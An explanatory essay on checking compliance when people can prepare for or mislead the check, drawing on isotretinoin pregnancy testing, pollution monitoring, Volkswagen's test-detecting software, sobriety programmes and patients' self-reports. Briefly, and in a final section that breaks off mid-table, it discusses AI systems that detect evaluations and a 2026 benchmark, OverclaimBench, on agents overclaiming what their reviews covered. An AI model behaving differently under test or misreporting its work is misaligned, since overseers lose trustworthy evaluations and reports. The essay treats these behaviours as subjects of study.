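Between March and December 2021, iPLEDGE authorised 1.8 million prescriptions and refused authorisation 2.9 million times. A prescription can be refused repeatedly before it is authorised. The most common reason, accounting for 45% of refusals, was that the patient had not answered the monthly questions. Many refusals had nothing to do with pregnancy. Over a year of later data on patients who could not get pregnant, 72% to 78% of refusals occurred because the doctor had not confirmed the monthly counselling online. The American Academy of Dermatology reports that the FDA has since decided to require this confirmation only at enrolment.

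The sharpest dispute was over the "19-day lockout". A patient who missed the seven-day window for her first prescription had to wait at least 19 days from her last test before taking another. About 15% to 20% of patients who could get pregnant missed that window. Dermatologists complained of delayed treatment and extra appointments, and AAD says its members sent the FDA about 600 messages in 2023 demanding changes.

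IPMG replied that the wait was essential because it had revealed 12 pregnancies since March 2017, all before the patient took any isotretinoin. Over the same period, the FDA counted 173,311 waits, or roughly 14,400 for each pregnancy found. The repeat test after the wait could also miss pregnancies. In a patient with a regular cycle, it could fall as early as day 20, and the FDA estimated that tests between days 20 and 24 would detect only 40% to 66% of pregnancies.

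More than 75% of the advisory committee voted to end the lockout, according to the AAD, and the FDA agreed. Under the 2026 rules, a patient who misses the window can repeat the test immediately, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026). If she has not yet had her first prescription, she must still take the repeat test in a medical setting. An immediate test will miss some very recent conceptions that the lockout would have caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how one weighs a few severe harms against delays for many thousands of patients, but the 12 cases are a small benefit for delays on that scale.

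### Testing at home

Home testing is harder to defend on the evidence, because it makes a test close to a declaration. The FDA first allowed it during the COVID-19 pandemic. At one American institution, 15.7% of 89 isotretinoin patients who tested at home deliberately falsified a result. Some sent their doctor a picture from the internet, and others reused or edited an old photograph of their own test.

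Some patients who falsified a result may have felt sure they weren't pregnant and wanted to save themselves the trouble of testing. The number of reported pregnancies also stayed about the same during the pandemic. But FDA could not compare the pregnancy rate of patients who tested at home with that of other patients. In the 2021 period, 66 of the 184 patients who became pregnant reported using a home test, though FDA had no record of how many patients used one overall.

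FDA staff advised against continuing home tests after the pandemic, but the agency decided to allow them during and after treatment, at the doctor's discretion. According to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the 2026 changes are meant to minimise the burden on patients, doctors and pharmacies while keeping use of the drug safe.

The compromise keeps the strongest evidence for the period before treatment, when a test can prevent exposure entirely. FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* confirms that patients must still take these tests in a medical setting. Doctors who accept home tests during treatment must guard against falsification. One method in the guide is to require a photograph of the test with the patient's name and the date handwritten. This makes it harder to reuse an old picture, but it can't show whose urine was tested.

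### Why the FDA ended the clozapine programme

The FDA went further with clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatment. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. American doctors had to submit regular blood counts to a central programme before pharmacists could dispense the drug. In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected doctors, pharmacists or patients to take part in the programme, and formally ended it that June.

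The agency ended the programme because it concluded that the programme was no longer needed for clozapine's benefits to outweigh the risk of neutropenia, and that ending it would reduce the burden on the health system and make the drug easier to obtain. The agency still recommends the blood tests, but no outside system now checks that a doctor has ordered one before the pharmacist dispenses the drug.

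The same step would remove more protection from isotretinoin. Clozapine patients can't prevent neutropenia by changing their behaviour, and a doctor who keeps testing can still detect it. With isotretinoin, prevention depends on what the patient does between appointments, and an unnoticed pregnancy at the start of treatment exposes the fetus from the first capsule. In the FDA's earlier experience with voluntary testing, 36% of women started without a pregnancy test, which is a good reason to keep at least that test as a condition of supply.

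## How often should compliance be checked when people can prepare for the check?

An isotretinoin patient knows weeks ahead when her next pregnancy test is due. This does little harm if she takes the test in a clinic, because knowing the date doesn't help her hide a pregnancy. But if a doctor is checking whether a patient takes a daily tablet, she can prepare by taking one on the morning of the check. This may explain some of the PrEPVacc participants whose blood showed a recent dose but low average use.

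### Better pill-taking before an appointment

Doctors call this pattern *white-coat adherence*. Poleon, Sabbagh and Racette (2022), in *Whitecoat Adherence in Patients With Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma*, measured it in 66 patients who used eyedrops to lower their eye pressure. The patients kept their drops in containers with electronic caps and knew the caps recorded every opening. On average, they took 85.5% of their doses between 14 and 4 days before an appointment and 88.5% in the last three days before it. Their adherence then fell from 87.0% in the three days after the appointment to 84.9% over the following days.

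A rise of three percentage points is small. The 29 patients whose adherence improved before the appointment had an average rise of 13.4 points, but the average for a group selected for improving is always positive. For someone on one dose a day, taking one more of the three doses due in three days raises adherence by 33 points, so some of the 29 probably improved by chance.

The rise was clear only in patients who already took at least 80% of their doses. Among the 17 patients with poorer adherence, the rate barely changed, going from 60.9% to 61.8%. That group is too small for a firm conclusion, and Poleon and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find a rise in patients with poor adherence.

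White-coat adherence, in which patients take their medicine more reliably around appointments, can mislead a doctor even when it lasts only a day or two. Glaucoma eyedrops work for 12 to 24 hours, so an eye-pressure reading mostly reflects the latest doses. If a patient neglects the drops for weeks and resumes them in time for the appointment, the doctor may see a normal reading and conclude that the treatment is working while the patient's sight gets worse.

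Patients who do this aren't necessarily trying to deceive anyone, since the appointment may just remind them. *Refractory Pediatric Psoriasis and Atopic Dermatitis* compares them to students who practise more before a piano lesson, and recommends an early return visit to get patients started on a new treatment. If appointments prompt compliance, scheduling more of them should increase it.

Constant recording seems to affect adherence less than an appointment does, and it gives patients no particular day to prepare for. In *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?*, researchers randomly gave 226 adults with type 2 diabetes their tablets in either electronic containers that recorded every day or ordinary packaging. After eight weeks, the group with electronic containers rated its adherence 0.4 points higher on a scale from 5 to 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

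### Cleaner air on monitored days

Organisations prepare for checks too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from a network of monitoring sites to judge whether counties keep fine particles in the air below national limits. To save money, many sites sample the air only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

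In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five unmonitored days between them. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution from 2001 to 2013 was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the sampling schedule is the most likely cause. Two comparisons support this. Zou found no such gap around sites that sampled every day, and after 490 sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. When a site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have sampled but hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving the same pollution to other days.

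The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7%, when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been well within the limit. The schedule therefore distorted readings most in the counties where the EPA most needed them to be accurate.

Factories would find it hard to coordinate this among themselves, but local governments face penalties if a county breaks the limit, and they can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue such a warning on a monitored day. This shows that officials respond to the schedule, but the warnings probably explain little of the gap, because the schedule seems to have influenced only about 100 of the 6,232 issued.

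More frequent checks seem to help. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency may greatly reduce strategic behaviour, but also notes signs of a response around some of these sites.

A local government that runs its own monitor can also stop it from sampling. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for suspicious gaps on days with pollution alerts, and found clusters of monitors with such gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. If an inspector ignores missing results, subjects have a reason to miss checks, so a missed check should have its own consequence.

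### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected an emissions test and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. The company therefore didn't need to know the date of a test. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health.

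Testing the cars in a laboratory on random dates would not have exposed the software, because the software recognised the test procedure. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* explains that regulators investigated after researchers at West Virginia University measured unexpectedly high emissions from cars in use in 2014.

Unpredictable timing therefore solves only part of the problem. If the subject can recognise a check when it begins and change its behaviour quickly enough, the result shows only how it behaves under observation. Tests of AI systems have the same problem when the system can tell it is being tested (evaluation awareness). An inspector needs either a check that resembles ordinary operation or a test that detects what happened before the subject knew about the test. A dried blood spot is a test of the second kind, because a patient who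 learns of it that morning can't make up for eight weeks of missed tablets.

### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose an inspector picks acts at random and the subject can't tell which ones. Let p be the share of acts that are violations and s the sensitivity of the check. One check finds a violation with probability ps, because the inspector has to pick a violation and then detect it. It finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. If the checks are independent, all n of them find nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n, so:

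Chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

With a violation rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, ps is 0.045, and 66 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Rarer violations need many more:

| Share of acts that are violations | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 |
| 5% | 66 |
| 1% | 332 |

When the violation rate is small, the number of checks needed is roughly 3/ps. The total number of acts hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks, so 66 checks work about as well for 10,000 acts as for a million.

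Independence means that the result of one check doesn't change the chances for the next. Clustered violations break this assumption if the checks are clustered too. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, five of whom take none of their tablets while the other 95 take all of them. The share of missed doses is 5%, as before. If the clinic picks 66 doses at random from all 100 patients, the formula still holds. If it makes the 66 checks on only three patients, 22 doses each, it will usually find nothing, because the chance of picking at least one of the five is only about 14%.

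Repeating a check helps less when the same error can affect every result, as when a clinic retests the same urine sample. If one violator in ten can pass the check every time, repeating it will never catch that person.

How an inspector picks the dates also matters. With one surprise check on a random day each month, a subject checked on the 5th knows that nobody will return until the next month. The inspector can avoid this by deciding at random each day, with a one-in-30 chance of a check, so that a check today doesn't change the chance of one tomorrow. But about 36% of 30-day months would then pass without a check, which a manager may find hard to accept.

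### How likely must a check be to deter someone?

Finding violations afterwards is one aim of checking, and preventing them is another. Suppose complying costs the subject c, in money, time or discomfort, and a detected violation brings a penalty F. If the inspector checks any given act with probability q, a subject who violates pays the penalty with probability qs and expects to lose qsF. Complying is at least as attractive when this expected loss is no smaller than c:

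q ≥ c / (sF)

If complying costs 10, the penalty is 100 and the sensitivity is 90%, q has to be at least 10/90 (about 11%, or one act in nine) for compliance to be the better choice. Wrongly penalising compliant subjects would raise this figure slightly.

A less sensitive check has to happen more often. The pregnancy test in the first section's invented example had a sensitivity of only 20% for skipped contraception, so with the same cost and penalty, q would have to be 50%. If c is greater than sF, even checking every act is not enough.

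Volkswagen illustrates that limit. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, a total of about $7,300 per affected vehicle. But its software had reduced the sensitivity of the standard laboratory test almost to zero, so testing every car that way would not have deterred the company, however large the penalty.

### Why both sides keep the other guessing

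The deterrence condition takes the rate of checking as fixed. In practice, checking takes resources, and an inspector has little reason to keep doing it if everyone complies. Game theorists model this as an *inspection game*, in which each side chooses its best response to the other.

Suppose a check costs the inspector 9, and a violation costs the inspector 200 unless the check catches it in time. The other numbers are the same as before. The table gives the average result for each side:

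| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject complies | Subject −10, inspector −9 | Subject −10, inspector 0 |
| Subject violates | Subject −90, inspector −29 | Subject 0, inspector −200 |

No fixed pair of choices by the inspector and the subject is stable, because one of them can always do better by switching when the other's choice is predictable. If the inspector always checks, the subject complies, and the inspector would do better to save the cost of checking. But if the inspector then never checks, the subject violates, and the inspector would do better to start checking again.

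The game is stable only when both sides choose at random, at specific rates. The inspector checks 11% of the time, which makes complying and violating equally good for the subject. The subject violates 5% of the time, because at that rate a check saves the inspector 9 on average (5% × 90% × 200), which equals the cost of checking. If violations were rarer, the inspector would stop checking and violations would rise again.

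Doubling the penalty to 200 halves the rate of checking to about 5.6% but leaves violations at 5%, because the violation rate depends on the inspector's costs, not the subject's.

If an inspector makes a binding promise to check 12% of acts whatever the results, compliance is always the subject's best choice. The inspector then loses an average of about 1.1 per act, compared with 10 without the promise. The promise is hard to keep because checks that never find anything look like a waste of money to whoever sets the budget.

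These models assume that the subject knows the odds of being caught and weighs them calmly. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economics of enforcement, has separate sections on mistakes, repeat offenders and imperfect knowledge of the odds. The models also treat every violation as a choice, but a patient who forgets a tablet hasn't chosen to skip it. They also leave out that a larger penalty gives people more reason to hide a violation, which can make the check less sensitive.

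### Should admitting a violation earn a lower penalty?

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that people who report their own violations should pay a penalty equal to, or slightly below, what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet.

Suppose the authority checks 12% of subjects, with the same 90% sensitivity and penalty of 100. A violator who keeps quiet expects to pay 10.8. If the penalty after an admission is 10.5, a violator who cares only about the average cost will admit. Violating still costs almost as much, so hardly anyone has a new reason to do it. The authority no longer needs to check those who admit, so if 200 of 1,000 subjects do, the number of checks falls from 120 to 96. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a small, certain penalty instead of risking a large one.

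The size of the discount matters. If the penalty after admission were above 10.8, these violators would not admit their violations. If it were only 2, everyone for whom compliance costs more than 2 would do better to violate the rule and admit it. A full amnesty for future violations would therefore produce honest reports but much less compliance. The argument also depends on continued checks, since a subject who runs no risk of detection has no reason to accept even a reduced penalty.

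A single penalty discount for self-reporting may not suit everyone. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, consider offenders who learn after the act how likely they are to be caught. An offender who knows of a witness may come forward for a reduced penalty that someone who was alone would refuse.

Most of the field evidence is about whether people admit noncompliance, and it broadly fits the theory. People admitted more when they had less to lose by being honest, as at the end of FEM-PrEP, or when detection seemed more likely, as in some of the bogus pipeline experiments.

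The theory fits the iPLEDGE rule on abstinence less well. Patients who report that they are no longer abstinent lose a month of treatment, and those who stay silent are very unlikely to be found out, so the theory predicts that nobody would report. Some patients do anyway, perhaps because they fear harming a fetus.

None of this tests the most important claim, that a discount can encourage admissions without encouraging violations. Kaplow and Shavell note that American law already treats people who report some violations more leniently, and makes it a crime for a driver to leave an accident without reporting it. These examples show that lawmakers use the idea, but they don't show how well it works. A better test would offer the discount to randomly chosen subjects and use outside evidence to compare their violations with those of the other subjects.

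### Breath tests twice a day in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme tested another way to deter violations, by making detection very likely and keeping the penalty small. The programme began in 2005 for people rearrested for drink-driving, and judges later extended it to other offences involving alcohol. Participants must stop drinking altogether. Most take a breath test every morning and evening, and others wear a bracelet that detects alcohol. Anyone who fails or skips a test goes straight to jail, typically for a day or two.

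Participants know when each breath test will happen. The programme relies on short gaps between tests, because alcohol leaves the body within hours. A test can still miss some drinking since the previous one, but someone who drinks heavily and often is likely to fail before long.

Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues report in *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* that courts ordered about 3.7 million breath tests from 2005 to 2010. Participants passed 99.3% of the tests, failed 0.36% and missed 0.34%. Because each person took so many tests, the roughly 17,000 participants still averaged about 1.5 failed or missed tests each.

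Kilmer and colleagues tested whether the programme reduced harm by comparing changes in counties that adopted it with changes over the same period in counties that had not. Arrests for repeat drink-driving fell by 12% and arrests for domestic violence by 9%. First arrests for drink-driving did not fall, which makes sense for a programme aimed mainly at repeat offenders. There was no clear change in total traffic crashes, and a 4% fall among male drivers aged 18 to 40 could have been due to chance.

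County-wide effects are impressive for a programme that covers a small part of a county's population. But judges and sheriffs decided when each county joined, so other changes at the same time could explain part of the result.

Studies of individuals support the same conclusion. *Saving lives and reducing crime* (Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia, 2024) reports that repeat drink-drivers in the programme had a 49% lower risk of re-arrest than non-participants within one year, 35% lower within two years and 26% lower within three. One would expect the difference to shrink like this if testing deters people mostly while it lasts. Participants may also have differed from other offenders in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Kilmer, Midgette and Nicosia have evaluated the programme for years and still call for a randomised trial to answer the remaining questions about its design.

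### Why HOPE did less

A programme built on similar principles had weaker results when researchers did run such a trial. Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, combined regular random drug tests with a few days in jail for each violation of probation. ICJIA's *24/7 Sobriety Program Summary* notes that the original was associated with less drug use and fewer re-arrests. To see whether other places could repeat this, researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) gives the results:

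| Outcome | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Committed at least one recorded violation | 89% | 82% |
| Re-arrested | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| Convicted of a new offence | 28% | 26% |

HOPE improved attendance, and the trial found some benefit for drug use after six and 12 months, but the researchers concluded that it did not reduce reoffending. People in HOPE had more recorded violations. This doesn't prove that they behaved worse, because officers find more violations when they test more often, even if behaviour stays the same.

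The results may differ partly because the studies were designed differently. The HOPE trial assigned people at random, so it gives a more reliable estimate than the South Dakota comparisons, which may overstate the benefit. The researchers also stress that the value of HOPE depends on what it replaces, since a stricter version of probation has less to add where ordinary probation already works reasonably well.

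The programmes also control different behaviour. 24/7 Sobriety targets drinking, mostly among people arrested for drink-driving, so preventing the drinking prevents the offence. HOPE enforces a wider set of probation rules, and a person who passes every drug test may still harm others by stealing or fighting.

Detection was probably less certain in HOPE too, because people can sometimes get away with a violation when drug tests are random. *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making* (Midgette, Loughran and Tahamont, 2021) examined the effect of such uncertainty by comparing 24/7 Sobriety in two states. South Dakota counts any detectable alcohol as a violation. Montana copied the programme but allowed a breath-alcohol reading of up to 0.02, so a participant who has a drink can't be sure of failing.

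After 30 days, participants in Montana were 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to have violated the rules than similar participants in South Dakota, nearly double the rate. Montana's rule was looser, so it should have produced fewer violations if people drank the same amount. Midgette and colleagues argue that people who face an almost certain loss will gamble on any chance of avoiding it. A simpler possible explanation is that some people who allow themselves one drink go on to have several. The states may also differ in ways that matching the participants did not account for.

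Midgette and colleagues cite tax evasion experiments in which uncertainty about the odds of being caught made people more compliant when detection was unlikely, but less compliant when it was nearly certain. If they are right, an inspector who can check only one act in nine should keep the dates secret, while one who can check almost every act does better to publish the schedule and the exact rule, as South Dakota does. Zou's results fit this, since a public schedule did no visible harm at sites that sampled every day.

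Checking that often burdens the people who have to comply. South Dakota's participants must travel to a test site twice a day and pay $2 a day for breath tests. A critic quoted by South Dakota News Watch objects that people can lose their jobs when they are jailed and that the fees fall on those who can't afford them. A smaller penalty might work just as well, because the deterrence condition allows F to fall as q rises. Kilmer and colleagues ask whether four hours in a holding cell would deter people as much as a night in jail, and leave the question for future trials.

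## When is the subject's own report the better evidence?

A breath test can show that someone in South Dakota's programme has been drinking, but not why, so a court that wants to know the reason has to ask them. Similarly, a doctor has to ask patients whether a new drug makes them feel sick, because no laboratory test measures nausea.

### Facts that only the subject knows

Regulators accept self-reports as evidence about pain, nausea and other symptoms. FDA's *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (2009) defines a *patient-reported outcome* as a patient's own report about their health, without anyone else's interpretation. A manufacturer can use such reports to support a claim on a drug's label if the questionnaire used to collect them is well defined and reliable. FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025) updates this advice and, according to DiMe's *Regulatory spotlight*, will replace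 the 2009 guidance together with a forthcoming companion document.

Another person's account is often a poor substitute for the subject's own. The FDA discourages "proxy" reports, in which a parent or carer answers as if they were the patient. The parent of a toddler with itchy skin can report how much the child scratches, but not how strong the itch is.

The same problem arises with compliance when parents answer for older children. *Adherence to Oral Chemotherapy in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia during Maintenance Therapy* (Zeng, Heneghan and Badawy, 2023) reviewed 37 publications on a cancer that children and young people treat for years with tablets at home. Four of the publications compared parents' answers with those of adolescents. In three, the adolescents' answers implied 20% to 30% more non-adherence, but in the fourth, slightly less.

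Self-report is also the main evidence about why someone missed a dose. Families in these studies mentioned forgetting, children refusing the tablets, and the taste. Some adults stopped treatment because of liver side effects. A reminder that helps a forgetful patient could harm one whose liver can't tolerate the drug.

### Validating a questionnaire without an objective standard

The FDA notes that researchers can't compare most patient-reported outcomes with a gold standard, because none can exist for a symptom that only the patient feels. They have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

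Suppose researchers want a questionnaire that measures how much difficulty patients with weak legs have in daily life. They first interview patients about which activities matter and ask them how they understood each question. Next, patients whose condition is stable complete the questionnaire twice, far enough apart to have forgotten their first answers. If the two scores differ widely, the questionnaire is unreliable.

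The researchers also predict how strongly the scores should correlate with related measurements, such as leg strength and walking speed, and test the prediction. Patients with severe disease should score differently from those with mild disease, and scores should change when other evidence indicates that a patient has improved or got worse.

A questionnaire could pass all these tests even if every patient exaggerated. If everyone added two points to a ten-point score, the scores would still be consistent and separate severe disease from mild. This does little harm in a randomised trial in which patients don't know which treatment they received, because both groups exaggerate equally and the difference stays the same. A doctor deciding whether one patient took her tablets has no comparison group. The FDA's acceptance of symptom reports is therefore a weak reason to believe a patient who claims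 to have complied.

### Why an admission deserves more weight

*Comparison of self-report and electronic monitoring of 6MP intake in childhood ALL* (Landier, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared self-reported intake with electronic bottle-cap records for 416 children with leukaemia. The researchers classed only two as under-reporters and 98 as over-reporters, whose reports exceeded the cap's record by at least five days a month in at least half the months studied.

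Zeng and colleagues give the sensitivity of these reports for non-adherence as 53% and the specificity as 96%. From these figures we can calculate how strongly each kind of answer should change a doctor's mind:

Weight of an admission = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 53% / 4% ≈ 13

Weight of a claim of compliance = specificity / (1 − sensitivity) = 96% / 47% ≈ 2

A family's admission of non-adherence multiplies the odds that the child missed doses by about 13, while a claim of compliance only doubles the odds that the child took them. About 40% of the patients were non-adherent, according to The Hospitalist's *ALL patients over-report their 6MP compliance, researchers say* (2015). At that rate, 40 of 100 families would be non-adherent, and 21 of those would admit it. Two or three of the 60 adherent families would also report non-adherence. About 90% of admissions would therefore be right,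 but a quarter of the families who claimed to comply would be non-adherent.

The difference makes sense if admitting non-compliance has unpleasant consequences. A mother who gave every tablet has no reason to say she missed some and invite a lecture. A mother who did miss some may still say so, because she wants to be honest or needs help. These consequences keep many non-compliant people quiet, but they prevent nearly all false admissions.

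Admissions can also predict later test results. In one study of 51 adolescents that Zeng and colleagues review, those who reported lower adherence were 3.5 times more likely to later have low levels of the drug's breakdown products. Another study found no relation between scores on two questionnaires and levels of a breakdown product. The choice of question may explain some of this inconsistency. In a third study, one questionnaire classed 73% of adolescents as non-adherent and another classed only 12%, so an "admission" on the first may have meant very little.

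Admissions are weaker evidence when people gain by making them. Suppose a clinic gave a shopping voucher to every family that reported missed doses, and half the compliant families falsely reported them to get one. Even if every non-compliant family reported missed doses too, they would be only twice as likely as compliant families to do so, down from 13 times. The same problem arises when a patient reports severe pain to get an opioid prescription, or when developers reward an AI system for confessing.

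An admission is weaker evidence when it has no adverse consequences for the subject, since people may tick a box carelessly or agree that they "sometimes forget" out of modesty. A reduced penalty for admitting a violation preserves some of those consequences, but a full amnesty doesn't. Even an admission with adverse consequences may be incomplete, because someone can admit missing two tablets to avoid discussing twenty.

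### Does trust make reports more accurate?

If people withhold information because they fear disapproval, a patient who trusts her clinic should be more candid. *Trust in the provider and accurate self-reported PrEP adherence among adolescent girls* examined this in HPTN 082, a study that offered PrEP to women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Three months after enrolment, 354 women used a computer to answer questions about taking their PrEP tablets and about their trust in staff, and gave dried blood spot samples.

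The researchers counted a drug level as high if it suggested at least four tablets a week and low if it suggested fewer than two. They set aside 84 women with levels in between. The others divided as follows:

| What the woman reported | High drug level | Low drug level |
|---|---|---|
| Took tablets every day or most days | 83 | 126 |
| Took them less often or never | 5 | 56 |

The blood spots supported 56 of 61 admissions of low use (92%), but only 83 of 209 claims of good adherence (40%). As in the leukaemia study, admissions were usually right, but many people who did not comply did not admit it. Only 31% of the women with low levels admitted low use.

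Women who said they had a strong, trusting relationship with staff had 3.7 times the odds of being among the 83 rather than the 126 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 11.5). The researchers suggest that training staff to build trust may make reporting more accurate.

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Both groups claimed good adherence, but only one had taken the drug. Trust may have helped women take their tablets without making anyone more honest about missing them. Testing honesty requires comparing the 56 women who admitted low use with the 126 who denied it, and none of the three questions about trust distinguished those groups. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but over-reporting was common even though 86% of the women expressed trust in the staff.

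Clinics have other reasons to earn patients' trust. The same article cites interviews describing patients in Africa who abandoned HIV treatment after staff treated them disrespectfully, and a clinic can't get reports from patients who have left.

### Does testing make people more candid?

A test could encourage honesty by making a false answer pointless, or discourage it by making patients feel like suspects. The evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger.

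Former VOICE participants spoke more openly about missed doses after seeing their drug levels, but by then admitting them carried little risk. The families in the leukaemia study over-reported even though, as The Hospitalist notes, they knew the caps were recording them. Perhaps they forgot about the caps, or expected nobody to compare the records with their answers. In HPTN 082, staff gave half the women feedback on their drug levels at months two and three. The trust analysis adjusted only for study site, so it doesn't show whether this feedback made the women's reports more accurate.

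Zeng and colleagues describe another leukaemia programme, in which pill counts initially classed 72% of patients as non-adherent. After staff sent reminders and letters and confronted families directly, the figure fell to 22% within three months, then rose to 45% at two years. The programme had no control group. Families may have given more tablets, or they may have learned to return fewer. Zeng and colleagues found no study that checked such pill counts against drug levels.

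Researchers could find out whether testing makes patients more candid by taking blood from everyone, with their consent, and telling only a randomly chosen group that the clinic will test them and share the results. If that group's reports matched its blood results more closely than the other group's did, testing would have improved candour. The researchers would also need to count how many people in each group stopped attending.

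### What objective checks cost

In the HPTN 082 trust analysis, the researchers put the price of a plasma test at $50 to $150 and that of a dried blood spot test at about $200. The World Health Organization recommends checking adherence to PrEP every three months, so using dried blood spots to test 1,000 patients would cost about $800,000 a year. Zeng and colleagues report that an electronic bottle cap cost $130 in 2015, plus $595 for the equipment and software to read it.

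*Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* prefers self-report in ordinary practice partly because it is cheaper. In that study, kidney-transplant patients' reports agreed fairly well with electronic monitoring. This agreement is only modest support for self-report, because the patients operated the monitoring device themselves and their reports showed no correlation with levels of the drug in their blood.

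Testing can also harm patients. Many people find observed urine tests humiliating. If a tenofovir result leaks, an employer or relative could mistake a woman's PrEP for HIV treatment.

Falsely accusing patients of missing doses can damage the relationship that makes them willing to admit anything. *Thiopurine dose intensity and treatment outcome in childhood lymphoblastic leukaemia* explains that a child may have low levels of the drug's breakdown products because the body absorbs it poorly or the parents gave it with milk. The laboratory can partly distinguish poor absorption from missed tablets by measuring two breakdown products. If absorption is poor, one should still be relatively high when the other is low, whereas missed tablets leave both very low.

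Doctors can't avoid these drawbacks by judging patients' honesty themselves. *Aerosol Therapy in Asthma* reports that clinicians identified only 55% of patients whose accounts conflicted with electronic monitoring.

The reply to all these objections is that someone other than the subject may bear the risk of a false report. A fetus can't consent to its mother's isotretinoin treatment, and a child with leukaemia depends on parents to give the tablets. In the studies Zeng and colleagues reviewed, children who missed more than 5% or 10% of doses had about three to four times the risk of relapse. A person who risks only her own health has a much stronger claim to refuse a test.

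Still, harm to others justifies a check only if the result would help prevent that harm. The observed-dosing trials didn't show a clear improvement in tuberculosis cures, so the fact that tuberculosis spreads doesn't by itself justify the burden of daily observation.

### When the report and the test disagree

Since admissions and claims of compliance differ so much in weight, a clinic shouldn't treat every disagreement between a report and a test in the same way. The following rule takes the difference into account:

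| Report | Test | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | No flag | Continue routine checks |
| Admitted a lapse | Flag | Ask why and offer help |
| Admitted a lapse | No flag | Believe the admission, ask when and why |
| Complied | Flag | Ask about other explanations and use a different kind of test |
| Complied | Second test confirms the flag | Discuss the results and change the control |

A patient who admits missing doses but passes the test probably did miss them. The lapse may have fallen outside the detection window, or she may have resumed her tablets before the appointment. *Adherence to 6-Mercaptopurine in children and adolescents with Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* studied 52 children and classed 84.6% as adherent by blood test, 94.2% by their parents' reports and 80.8% overall. If "overall" means adherent on both measures, the parents' reports identified two non-adherent children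 whom the blood test had missed. An admission that brings a reward is an exception and needs testing like any other convenient claim.

When a patient says she has complied but a test suggests otherwise, the clinic should treat non-compliance as only a possibility. A current leukaemia trial does this. According to *DNA-incorporated thioguanine to detect potential non-adherence to maintenance therapy*, 6% of the trial's 3,074 blood samples fell below preset limits, and the trial's rule is to tell the doctor about "potential" non-adherence. The doctor can then ask the family about other possible causes, such as milk, vomiting or a recent change of dose.

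A second test may not settle the question. In one study that Zeng and colleagues cite, 63% of patients with low levels of both breakdown products also had poor bottle-cap records, but the cap records of the other 37% suggested they were taking the drug. Those patients may have opened the bottle without taking the tablet, or their bodies may have processed the drug unusually. A nurse could watch such a patient take every dose for three weeks, about the time the breakdown products take to accumulate, and then repeat the blood test. If the levels rose, the patient had probably been missing doses. If they stayed low, the doctor should look for a medical cause.

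If a pregnancy test result is doubtful, a pharmacist can withhold isotretinoin until a laboratory has checked it, just as VOICE staff paused the study product after a positive HIV test.

Changing the control makes sense when a second test confirms the problem, or when a patient keeps admitting the same lapse. If a woman often forgets her contraceptive pill, more tests will only confirm that she forgets it, while an implant would remove the daily task. If no test can detect the act and a false report could seriously harm someone else, the clinic should also look for a control that doesn't depend on the patient's word, provided the patient accepts it.

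## How accurate are AI systems' reports of their own work?

An AI agent's actions are usually easier to check than a patient's use of her tablets, which takes a blood test or an electronic bottle cap to verify. The agent's execution record already contains the commands it ran and the files it opened, so researchers can compare that record with the final report the agent writes for the person who set the task.

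Users often rely on the report alone because following every action would take much of the time they hoped to save by delegating the task. Other agents that continue the work may rely on it too.

### Reviews that left files unopened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately agents report the extent of their reviews. In each of the five tasks in its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and states what its review covered. The researchers planted defects in the files to see whether the agent would find them.

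| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
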